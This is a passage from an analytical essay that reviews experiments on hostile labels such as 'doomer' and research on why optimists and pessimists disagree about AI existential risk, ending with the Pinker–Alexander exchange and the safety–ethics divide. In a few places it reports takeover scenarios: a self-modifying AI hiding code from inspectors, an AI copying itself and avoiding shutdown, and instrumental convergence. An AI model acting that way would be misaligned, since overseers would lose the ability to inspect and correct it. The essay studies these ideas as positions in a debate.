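| California, presidential election, 2008 | 88 | 11 points higher |
| New Jersey, governor, 2009 | 214 | 14 points higher |
| Primaries in three states, 2014 | Over 4,200 | About the same |
| Governors of three states and mayor of Houston, 2015 | About 3,100 | About the same, or 3.6 points higher in a reanalysis |
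| Seven states, presidential election, 2016 | 2,219 | 2.6 points lower |

The original samples were small. If 80% of people vote, the difference between two groups of 44 has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, so a gap of 11 points could easily arise by chance. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) also note in *Big if true* that efforts to raise turnout usually increase it by zero to four points, so an 11-point gain would have made changing a verb to a noun one of the most powerful methods anyone had found.

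*Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (2016) reported the first failed attempt to replicate the result. Both the noun and the verb versions also raised turnout less than a much shorter ordinary reminder. Bryan's team objected that most of the primaries were uncompetitive, so being a voter in them meant little. The replicators then tested the wording in closer contests in 2015 and again found no effect.

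In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed the 2015 data. They pointed out that the replicators had included some people who had probably already voted, and used a statistical model with 120 control variables, many of which overlapped. Bryan and colleagues ran 270 alternative models and found a median gain of 3.6 points for the noun. When they added models based on the replicators' choices, the median fell to 2.9 points. They acknowledged that they weren't impartial, and chose a method that would show how much each decision affected the result.

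Their criticism of the model was reasonable, but a further experiment contradicted their findings. In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) registered their design and analysis in advance and surveyed people the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9% with the noun, 78.5% with the verb and 77.8% among people who answered questions about shopping instead. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the noun's effect of about −6.6 to +1.4 points, which excludes both the original 11 to 14 points and the 3.6 points from the reanalysis. In the three states where the race looked close, the difference was practically zero.

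These experiments are a good reason to distrust large effects from small changes of wording, especially in small samples. They don't refute the experiment with Rose's carrots, because they tested whether a noun changes what people do, whereas Gelman and Heyman tested what children infer about somebody else.

"Doomer" is also a loaded word, unlike "voter". Gelman and colleagues find it much more believable that people respond to wording with a favourable or hostile meaning than to cues that ought to be irrelevant. In their example, support for letting gay people serve in the US military was 10 points higher when a survey said "gay" instead of "homosexual", which was then more often a pejorative. "Doomer" could therefore affect survey answers because it sounds insulting, even if it doesn't lead people to infer a fixed trait.

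### From a trait or motive to lower trust

A label can harm a speaker by suggesting poor judgement or bad motives. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared these two kinds of attack. They showed participants twelve scientific claims from named researchers, such as a Dr Martinez's claim that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were fictional or obscure, so few participants would already have had firm opinions about them.

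Half the claims appeared alone, and each of the others came with a sentence that attacked the research, the researcher or both. Participants rated every claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", with instructions to judge whether the claim was true rather than whether they liked the scientist. The table shows how many points each attack lowered support.

| What the sentence alleged | 439 students | 199 adults |
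|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist made up data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist made up data for an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist was sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

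Learning that Dr Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker lowered support about as much as learning that his study had no control group. Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw in the study to lower support more than a purely personal attack would. The effect of a conflict of interest was moderate in both samples, at 0.41 standard deviations among the students and 0.58 among the adults.

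The attacks on competence had no statistically significant effect, but they may have had some effect. Among the students, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of "sloppy" ran from about 0.02 to 0.28 points, which excludes zero. Barnes and colleagues didn't count this result as significant because they had set a stricter threshold to allow for six comparisons. If calling a scientist sloppy does any harm, it does far less than mentioning a conflict of interest.

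Participants may have been right to react strongly to the consulting fees, since a company can pay for a favourable result and people reading a questionnaire can't inspect the data. It is harder to defend treating the fees as at least as serious as the lack of a control group, because without one the study can't show that the powder did anything. Scientists may weigh the two problems differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the quality of a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the source of funding did. They suggest that its results may differ from theirs because of who took part or what it measured.

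If this pattern holds for AI, calling someone a "doomer", which is a comment on temperament, may do less damage than accusing them of profiting from alarm. Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" does both, and "Industrial Complex" may do most of the damage. But participants in the experiment read the allegations as plain facts from a neutral source. A reader who hears the same accusation from a rival investor can discount it, and the accused can answer. Barnes and colleagues attribute their results to a loss of trust in the scientists. That explanation is likely, but they measured support for the claims and didn't ask participants how much they trusted the scientists.

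### Guessing a scientist's politics from the topic

People may assign a speaker to a side before anyone applies a label. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018), Vraga, Myers and colleagues had 808 American adults read part of a newspaper opinion piece by a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. He warned about marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, depending on the group, but never proposed a policy.

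Readers still drew conclusions about his politics. On a five-point scale, they rated him 0.46 points more conservative when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu, and 0.25 points more liberal when he warned about climate change. The shifts were modest, and on average readers placed him near the political centre whatever he wrote about.

He was also rated less credible on the controversial topics. On an eight-point scale, his credibility was 0.56 points lower for the marijuana article than for the flu article, and 0.33 points lower for the climate change article (about 0.4 and 0.25 standard deviations). Across the whole sample, his perceived politics didn't explain these differences.

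But when Vraga and colleagues separated liberals from conservatives, they found effects that did not show in the average. Appearing conservative in the marijuana article raised Dr Wilson's credibility by 0.22 points among conservatives and lowered it by 0.40 among liberals. Appearing liberal in the climate article lowered his credibility by 0.23 points among conservatives and made almost no difference among liberals.

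"Doomer" could divide an audience in the same way. Suppose the word lowered trust by 0.3 points among people who want faster AI development and raised it by 0.3 among those who want a slowdown, who might hear it as a sign that the speaker was on their side. If the audience were split evenly, the average effect would be zero, and a researcher who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that the word had no effect.

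The study has several weaknesses as evidence about labels. Vraga and colleagues varied the topic, and marijuana differs from flu in many ways besides politics. They didn't randomize how conservative Dr Wilson seemed, so some readers may have distrusted him first and then decided he belonged to the other side. A programming error also gave the credibility scale eight buttons but only seven numbers, although this affected every group equally.

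The finding about topics matters for AI because someone who talks about human extinction may seem to belong to a camp even if nobody calls them a "doomer". A fair test of the word therefore has to keep the topic the same.

### From lower trust to rejecting the claim

"Conspiracy theory" is probably the closest well-studied equivalent of "doomerism", since people use both to dismiss an idea without answering it. Scholars had long assumed that calling an idea a conspiracy theory makes it less believable. Wood (2016) found in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* that nobody had tested this assumption, and expected to confirm it.

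In Wood's first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some read about "the conspiracy theory that" the government had done something, and others about "the idea that" it had. The fifteen speculative claims averaged 2.46 under either label. The five claims about real events, such as the government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens, averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas. This difference was too small to be significant, and Wood had predicted one in the opposite direction.

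People might already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. He had 802 Americans read a realistic news article in which Canada's ruling party denied using public money to fund its re-election. The headline called the accusations either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations". Participants then rated the accusations from 1 to 7 on qualities such as how likely, convincing and worth considering they were. The average rating was 4.81 with the conspiracy headline and 4.89 with the corruption headline, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the effect of the conspiracy headline runs from 0.23 points lower to 0.07 points higher, so the phrase may have had a small effect but almost certainly didn't have a large one. The result was similar whether or not participants were generally inclined to believe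 conspiracy theories.

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, also found no evidence in a study of 170 people that the label reduced belief. According to PsyPost's summary, *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory impacts its credibility* (2022), they proposed instead that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe. The same could be true of "doomer". If people who use the word are less worried about AI, they may have been unworried before they started using it.

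These studies don't show that hostile labels are harmless. Wood suggests that "conspiracy theory" has some romantic appeal because of films in which the conspiracy turns out to be real, while "conspiracy theorist" suggests someone paranoid. "Doomer", like "conspiracy theorist", describes a person. Wood's participants also answered anonymously, whereas someone in front of colleagues might keep quiet about a belief to avoid the label. In earlier research, Wood and Douglas found that online commenters argued hard against the label when others applied it to them, and very rarely applied it to their own views.

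Barnes's and Wood's results may differ because they tested different things. Barnes and colleagues gave people new information about a scientist, such as who paid him, while Wood changed the name given to accusations that people could read for themselves. A name that carries little new information may have little effect on belief, however rude it is. If so, "doomer" would matter most to people who know nothing else about the speaker or the argument, and to people who take it as information about the speaker's motives.

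A label could also have a real effect at every step and still hardly change belief. Suppose that calling someone a doomer makes their views seem 0.3 standard deviations more fixed, that each standard deviation of perceived fixedness lowers trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of lost trust lowers belief by 0.3 standard deviations. Belief then falls by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. These numbers are invented, and a label could also affect belief more directly. But the example shows why evidence for each step isn't enough to show that the label changes belief much.

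### An experiment that would test "doomer"

Researchers could test the effect of the word "doomer" by giving everyone the same short article, in which a computer scientist argues that outside auditors should examine powerful AI systems. They would randomly vary only the description of the author. One group would read about "a computer scientist", another about "a computer scientist who thinks AI could cause human extinction", and a third about "a computer scientist and AI doomer". The comparison between the last two groups matters most because it would help researchers tell whether readers were reacting to the label or to the belief it conveys.

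The experiment should measure each step separately. Participants could say how likely they think the author is to change position given new evidence, how competent and honest the author seems, and whether the argument for audits is convincing. To test whether the label makes people ignore arguments, researchers could also give half of each group a version with good reasons and half a version with poor ones. If "doomer" has this effect, the good version should have less of an advantage over the poor one when the label is present.

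Detecting a small effect takes many participants. For a standard test to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people. That is about 390 per group for an effect of 0.2, close to the size of Wood's groups, and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. Testing whether the label weakens good arguments takes roughly four times as many people in total as simply comparing two labels, if the effect is equally large.

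Vraga's results suggest asking participants beforehand, among other questions, whether they want AI development to go faster or slower, so that opposite reactions don't cancel out. At the end, researchers should ask what participants think "doomer" means, because some may never have heard the word and others may think of the cartoon. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with "AI safety researcher", "effective altruist" and "decel", and with "accelerationist" attached to an author who plays down the danger.

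A single reading may still be too short to show a label's effect. Wood discusses an older theory that a label has little effect at first but changes how people interpret what they learn later. Researchers could test this by sending participants ambiguous news about the same author a week later, without repeating the label, and asking for a new judgement.

If "doomer" lowered trust more than the plain description of the author's belief did, journalists would have a good reason to use the description instead. If both lowered trust equally, avoiding the word would do little to help people who warn about extinction, because readers would be reacting to the belief.

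## Which arguments get answered and what the two sides disagree about

The label "doomer" could mislead people about the dispute even if it did no harm to a speaker's credibility. "Doomer", "decel" and "accelerationist" suggest that people differ in temperament or values, with one side frightened and the other enthusiastic about progress. If that were the main difference, new evidence about AI would persuade hardly anyone. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact claims on which optimists and pessimists contradict each other. Most were about what AI will do and why, rather than what would be good or bad.

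### Tracing a disagreement to its roots

Koçak, Puranam and Truong, who work at business schools, analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models did most of the work. Claude and DeepSeek carried out each task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. The method has five steps:

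1. The models collect what each guest said about the effects of AI and extract the conclusions, along with the premises that support them. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most of which rested on four to seven premises.
2. They sort the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also add premises that a guest left unsaid but needed for the argument to make sense.
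3. They classify each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. On existential risk there were 87 optimistic, 16 neutral and 106 pessimistic conclusions.
4. They pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person. On existential risk this gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them (82%), nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.
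5. For each conflicting pair, they list the claims on which the two arguments contradict each other and ask which contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A contradiction that doesn't depend on any other is a "root divergence".

Guests stated far more facts than forecasts, so facts would cause more contradictions even if every premise were equally open to dispute. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the root divergences with its share of all premises. The table shows the results for existential risk.

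| Type of claim | Share of root divergences | Share expected from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so. All four differences in the table are statistically significant. Forecasts made up about a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the root divergences. Values caused fewer root divergences than chance would predict.

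Within a topic, optimists and pessimists also used much the same mix of premises, such as forecasts and values. Pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion, perhaps because they felt they had more to explain.

When the guests discussed AI companions, by contrast, values caused a third of the divergences rather than the expected quarter, because people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as real. The sample was too small for the excess to be statistically significant, but the result suggests that the method can detect a conflict over values when guests have one.

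Each side also makes many different arguments. The models grouped the existential-risk arguments by causal story and found 38 on one side and 32 on the other. Ten optimists said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others said AI lacks the dangerous drives that animals evolved, because people design it. A sudden breakthrough would refute the first argument but not the second. Critics who reply to "the doomers" or "the accelerationists" usually answer only one of these dozens of arguments.

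### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun appeared on episode 416 of the podcast and Roman Yampolskiy on episode 431. They weren't debating each other, but Koçak and colleagues could still compare what they said.

LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. If an AI system tries to manipulate someone, he argued, that person's own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will block the attempt like a spam filter. He also argued that past breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, and that knowledge of new breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

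Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and he compared the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would have to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no inspector would find them, and people who lose control of such a system won't get a second chance.

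The models found three root divergences:

- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Could many well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (a cause)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a danger from which nobody can recover? (a fact)

Four other contradictions followed from the first of these questions. Values weren't a source of conflict, since both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

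The third question is an odd fit for "current facts", because the answer is at least partly a forecast of whether an old pattern will hold for a new danger. Reclassifying it would strengthen the study's main finding.

The two conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, yet engineers manage the risk well enough for people to drive across. Yampolskiy therefore needs to show more than that safety can't be guaranteed. Suppose people had a constant yearly chance p of permanently losing control of AI. Their chance of getting through a century would be (1 − p)^100, which is about 90% if p is 0.1% and about 37% if p is 1%. A proof that p can't be zero doesn't establish how large it is. LeCun needs to explain why people could recover from the first serious failure and improve the system, as they can when a spam filter lets some spam through.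 Calling Yampolskiy a doomer or LeCun a denier doesn't address either point.

### Limits of the podcast study

One host chose the guests, and most of them came to discuss science and technology at length. People who trade insults on X may disagree about different things. Koçak and colleagues describe their speakers as experts or near-experts and make no claim about the general public.

Koçak and colleagues also studied the reasons people gave for their views, which may not be their actual reasons. A guest who dislikes regulation might be more inclined to believe that progress will be gradual, but a transcript would include only the forecast. Koçak and colleagues answer that they used models to infer unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of all the value premises they found. That helps only if the inferences were correct. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had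 no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction. But language models were also used to identify which contradictions were roots, which is a harder judgement.

The low figure for facts also needs careful interpretation, because speakers often support an argument with facts that nobody disputes, such as Yampolskiy's remark that perpetual motion is impossible. Such remarks raise the expected share for facts but give other guests nothing to contradict. The shortfall may therefore reflect guests' choice of undisputed facts rather than agreement about the current state of AI.

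Values may also matter more when people discuss what to do. The study compared Sam Altman's views on jobs with those of the investor Ray Dalio. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but two of the four root differences between them concerned values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to protect those it harms. People with the same forecasts could similarly disagree about pausing AI, because they might accept different numbers of deaths from delayed cures in exchange for a lower risk of extinction.

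### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Field's earlier survey of 111 AI experts. Field noted that people online had started calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist", and wanted to know which beliefs were behind the divide. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Their answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought others overstated catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own and that humans can always turn them off. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. These are beliefs about how AI will behave, which fits the podcast study's finding that the two sides differ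 mainly over causes and forecasts.

But the two clusters of beliefs don't correspond to two separate groups of people. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes someone who thinks catastrophe is less likely than the headlines suggest but still wants specialists to work on preventing it.

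Industry employees didn't fit the accelerationist stereotype either. Their average score for the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time was 1.86, compared with 2.14 among safety researchers. The groups were too small for that difference to be meaningful, but both averages were low, with no sign that industry employees despised safety work.

The groups were very small. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. People with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to answer. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the respondents, and most came from a single fellowship programme. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements.

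Field found a link between unfamiliarity with AI safety and low concern, based on how well the experts said they knew four terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. But in a results table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. The abstract and the table can't both be right. If the table is correct, more experts had heard of the idea than the abstract suggests.

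Testing vocabulary also makes it more likely that concern led to familiarity rather than the other way round. Another term tested was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for, roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The phrase circulates mainly among people who already worry about AI, so an engineer could have thought hard about whether a machine might resist being turned off without ever coming across it.

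For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical that it would produce explosive growth in AI's abilities than researchers at the leading companies, who build the most advanced systems. Building these systems while being readier to expect very rapid change makes little sense on a scale running from doomer to accelerationist. Almost all the interviewees favoured requiring more transparency. However, the group was small and partly hand-picked. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations.

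### Eight weeks of structured argument

If sceptics worry little about AI risk mainly because they don't know the arguments, teaching them the arguments should make them more worried. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues came close to testing this in April and May 2023, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state their disagreement fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

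The project brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI could be dangerous. Participants then argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also held a video call with a member of the other group, and the two summarized each other's views. Moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The table shows the median forecasts.

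| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will powerful AI exist by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
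| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than the usual definition.

The gap on the main question barely closed, and arguments may not explain even that small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more corrected a typing error.)

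Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups also didn't expect very different things in the near future. The researchers looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term danger. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

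One of their illustrations shows why even a good question helps so little. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it does, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The event would change this person's mind a lot, but it probably won't happen, and the participant will then end up slightly more worried.

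The two groups' estimates also depended on different questions. The concerned participants' estimates depended most on progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' depended more on whether AI led to lethal technologies or did something harmful to gain power. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would influence them. Each side could therefore answer its own most pressing question without persuading the other. Some popular topics, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years, had little bearing on either group's estimates.

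The two sides disagreed more deeply about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, so a claim that humanity would rapidly go extinct would need very strong evidence. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

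Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly moral. It does support that conclusion, but it also points to a disagreement about how far to trust a long chain of reasoning, which would be hard to fit into their five types of premise because it isn't about any step in the chain. Two people could accept every premise as fairly likely and still disagree about how much the conclusion should worry them.

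### Whether labels were the obstacle

The project is a useful test of the idea that people would agree about AI risk if they stopped calling each other names. Its participants were civil, well informed and able to describe their opponents' views accurately, yet they still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. Factional labels can't be the main reason people like these disagree.

Labels could still do harm elsewhere. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed strongly and seemed good at collaborating, and they had no comparison group that used hostile labels. A member of the public who stops listening at the word "doomer" never reaches the kind of discussion these participants had.

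Even the project's polite labels did not fit some people. Several "skeptics" considered themselves worried about AI. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another put "risk-concerned" in quotation marks when naming the other camp because he felt he belonged in it too. A third thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. By the end, the most worried skeptic put existential catastrophe at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4%. Their estimates were much closer to each other than to those of many people in their own groups, with estimates in the concerned group running as high as 55%.

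Scholars in other fields also rarely persuade each other outright. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned under what conditions each theory holds. AI forecasters can't easily do the same because they are arguing about a single event that may never happen.

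Some of the shorter-term forecasts can be checked against events. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. An OpenAI model did so in 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, superforecasters more than experts. This is a reason to trust their other AI forecasts somewhat less, but it doesn't show that AI will cause deaths.

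### Pinker and Alexander

An exchange in autumn 2026 shows how people answer each other without moderators. On 20 September Scott Alexander wrote on X that the psychologist Steven Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward put-downs. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker responded at length on 23 November. In a 2023 comment, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker had also criticized people who fear AI.

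The table separates some of the passages that deal with an argument from those that judge a person or a camp.

| Writer | Passage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, quoted by Alexander | An intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment | Makes an argument |
| Pinker | Most "doomer scenarios" are "preposterous" | Judges a set of claims |
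| Pinker, quoted by Marginal Revolution | People who fear AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of two other communities | Judges a camp, with a reason |
| Alexander | Each GPT model has been more intelligent than the last, and nothing suggests that progress will stop just short of human level | Answers an argument |
| Alexander | Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would improve much, and it kept improving | Tests a person's record |
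| Alexander | Pinker is "just being stubborn" | Judges a person |
| Alexander | Pinker's public writing on AI has been "dishonorable" | Judges a person's conduct |

Alexander says openly that he will answer Pinker's arguments "out of obligation" and then move on to "directly impugning your honor". Because he announces the shift, readers can at least judge the arguments separately from the attack.

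Alexander gives a substantial answer to Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines. He replies that people's mental abilities tend to rise and fall together, that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and that the AI models best at translation are also the best at sonnets and forecasting. He adds that OpenAI has a model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is strong evidence that AI's abilities improve together and haven't stopped at any limit Pinker expected. It bears less directly on Pinker's point about experiments, since a very intelligent system might still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

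Pinker's record also matters to the argument, because someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI deserves less trust when he forecasts its limits. But calling him stubborn makes a further claim about why he was wrong, which Alexander's examples can't establish.

Pinker says that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person, and that he never called Alexander "paranoid". But Alexander was complaining about what Pinker had said, or repeated from others, about "us", including claims that people fear AI because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker's distinction between ideas and people leaves out camps. A remark about a camp doesn't name anyone, so the speaker can sincerely deny insulting anyone, while each member can reasonably feel that the remark was about them.

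Pinker's 2023 remark about a "bad epistemic habit" is a judgement of this kind, but it also contains an argument, that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning from dubious assumptions. This is close to the sceptics' complaint in the Rosenberg project, so it deserves an answer. One answer is that length alone doesn't make a conclusion negligible. If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 26% chance that all six are true. To show that the risk is close to zero, Pinker has to show that at least some of the steps are very unlikely. Members of the criticized communities could easily miss Pinker's argument, since it came with a joke about their wanting to fill the galaxy with uploaded minds.

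Critics can also spend years answering an argument that the other side doesn't make. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion of an earlier round of this dispute in 2022, readers complained that Pinker showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the theory that a machine might seize resources because they would help it achieve whatever other goals it had. One reader quoted his suggestion that people who fear AI imagine it developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". Pinker may have known the theory and rejected it, but arguing that AI won't develop such a lust doesn't refute the theory, which doesn't assume that it will.

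Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the November essay, begins closer to what Alexander believes. It quotes "AI 2027", the forecast Alexander helped write, in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and gives Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three. In September Pinker had instead used the example of an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. But the November essay later mentions 2027 as the forecasters' most likely year in a way that could make readers think they expected extinction then, although the passage Pinker quotes at the beginning puts it in mid-2030.

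It is less clear how far apart the two men are on policy. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) says they agree that AI is dangerous, that governments should regulate it and that nobody should ban it. Pinker does call the dangers real in his September letter. But Robbins overstates their agreement on a ban, because the same piece describes Alexander as wanting either successful alignment research or a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. It also says Alexander wants limits on computing power, whereas Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for harm.

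People can reject a prediction of doom without attacking whoever made it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called such predictions "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. But he first defended Coxon against what he called lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and against an unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative. He then distinguished what Coxon could know, such as what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, from predictions outside Coxon's expertise. Marcus described the predictions as harshly as Pinker did, but made clear what he was disputing.

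People who share a label also disagree. In the autumn of 2026, Alexander argued against campaigns that focus on persuading AI developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He also wrote that much of Alexander's post fell below Alexander's own standards. Both men fear that AI could kill everyone and support campaigning for a global pause. Calling them both doomers would hide their disagreement over whether worried researchers should resign before a pause begins.

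## The division between AI safety and AI ethics

In a November 2022 talk on AI safety, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just gone on leave to work at OpenAI, admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) recounts the talk in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks Aaronson exaggerated, though less than one might wish. Häggström, a mathematician, has aspired to work in both fields but places himself mostly on the safety side.

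People in AI safety and AI ethics both want to stop AI from doing harm, and they differ mainly in which harms they study and how they explain those harms. The table draws mostly on *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025).

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Typical problems | Deceptive AI systems, loss of control, dangerous misuse | Biased decisions, loss of privacy, deepfakes, energy use |
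| Usual explanation of a failure | Developers gave the system the wrong objective | The system reproduces existing inequalities on a larger scale |
| Common methods | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses, studying its inner workings | Auditing systems in use, involving the people they affect |
| Intellectual roots | Bostrom and Yudkowsky on superintelligence, effective altruism | Critical theory, social studies of technology, applied ethics |

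The terms "long-term" and "near-term" are a poor way to distinguish AI safety from AI ethics, though writers often use them. Häggström points out that many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years, so "long-term" can confuse readers. Bristow and colleagues add that bias and discrimination won't go away soon, so "near-term" is wrong too.

### What each side says against the other

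Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of believing AI companies' hype and assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. These critics also say that the safety field recruits mostly well-off white men from elite universities, who worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to affect them. Some go further and attack the field's intellectual origins, as Gebru and Torres did with the label "TESCREAL".

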